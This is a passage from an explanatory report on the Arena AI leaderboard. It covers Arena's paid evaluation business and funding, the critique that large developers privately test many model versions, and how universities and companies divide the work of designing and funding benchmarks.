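A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. The ratings have no maximum, so the leaderboard can't saturate the way an exam does, but it can stop being useful if voters no longer notice the differences between good models or if they prefer a confident answer to a correct one.

In September 2025 Arena began selling detailed evaluations to developers and other businesses. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that by June 2026 this service was bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) describes its growth:

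| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | More than $100 million |

Arena raised more than 100 times the value of Snorkel's entire grants programme in ten months. Andreessen Horowitz is among its investors.

Critics questioned Arena's fairness before it started selling evaluations. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by researchers at the developer Cohere and several universities, argued that a few large companies could test many unreleased models privately and choose which to make public. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The paper also argued that large companies received far more of the voting data, which they could use to tune their models to voters' tastes.

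Arena's operators replied that their policy on private testing had been public since 2024, and that developers could submit as many models as they liked. They also said they published a score only for the version a developer released, so a company couldn't simply report its best private result.

The reply answers part of the criticism. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and luck moves each private rating by about 10 points. The top-rated one will appear about 20 points better than average, but that advantage disappears if Arena then rates it on new votes. If voters really do prefer some versions, the advantage remains. A company that can test 27 versions is more likely to find one that pleases voters, whether or not it is better at anything else. Cohere's own models also compete on the leaderboard, so some of the critics had an interest in the outcome, though the argument doesn't depend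 on their motives.

The paid service adds another conflict of interest, since Arena now earns money from developers whose models it ranks. In its October funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena said the world needs a neutral third party to test AI. It has a strong reason to protect its reputation, because nobody would pay for ratings that people didn't believe. Its customers could still press for rules that suit them all, such as generous private testing.

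Investors and customers were willing to pay far more for Arena than a university could, and the service needed engineers and computing power for tens of millions of visitors a month. The cost of expert questions can't explain why it left Berkeley, because users write the requests and judge the answers for free, and secrecy can't explain it either. A count by affiliation would record a move from academia to industry, but university researchers had already designed the method.

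### Designing a test and paying for it

These projects divide the work in different ways:

| Project | Who leads it | Who supplies the tasks | Who helps to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | A Berkeley group | Experts with past projects | Snorkel AI, UniPat AI and a philanthropic institute |
| OSWorld 2.0 | A Hong Kong laboratory | Mostly its own annotators | Snorkel AI, in services |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | A nonprofit and an open-source project, with a Stanford researcher | Volunteers and companies | Developers, data companies and others |
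| Arena | A company from Berkeley | Its users | Customers and investors |

Agents' Last Exam and OSWorld 2.0 are the strongest evidence that universities can still design hard tests. Academics chose what both benchmarks would measure and how to mark it, and they led the construction. For Humanity's Last Exam, academics wrote most of the questions, but a nonprofit and a data company ran the project.

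Universities have seldom paid for such tests alone. MMLU, for example, had both public and philanthropic support. Outside help now comes more often from companies with a commercial interest in the results, often as experts' time or computing credits. A public grant could buy the same things. GPQA cost $120,000, so $3 million in cash would pay for 25 benchmarks of that size.

Successful projects are also a biased sample. Snorkel's first announcement named six projects out of hundreds of applications, and nobody has counted the groups that abandoned a hard benchmark because they couldn't find experts or money. Berkeley and Stanford have famous researchers and close ties to technology companies, which help them attract volunteers and sponsors. A less well-known university might have an equally good idea for a test but lack the experts or money to build it.
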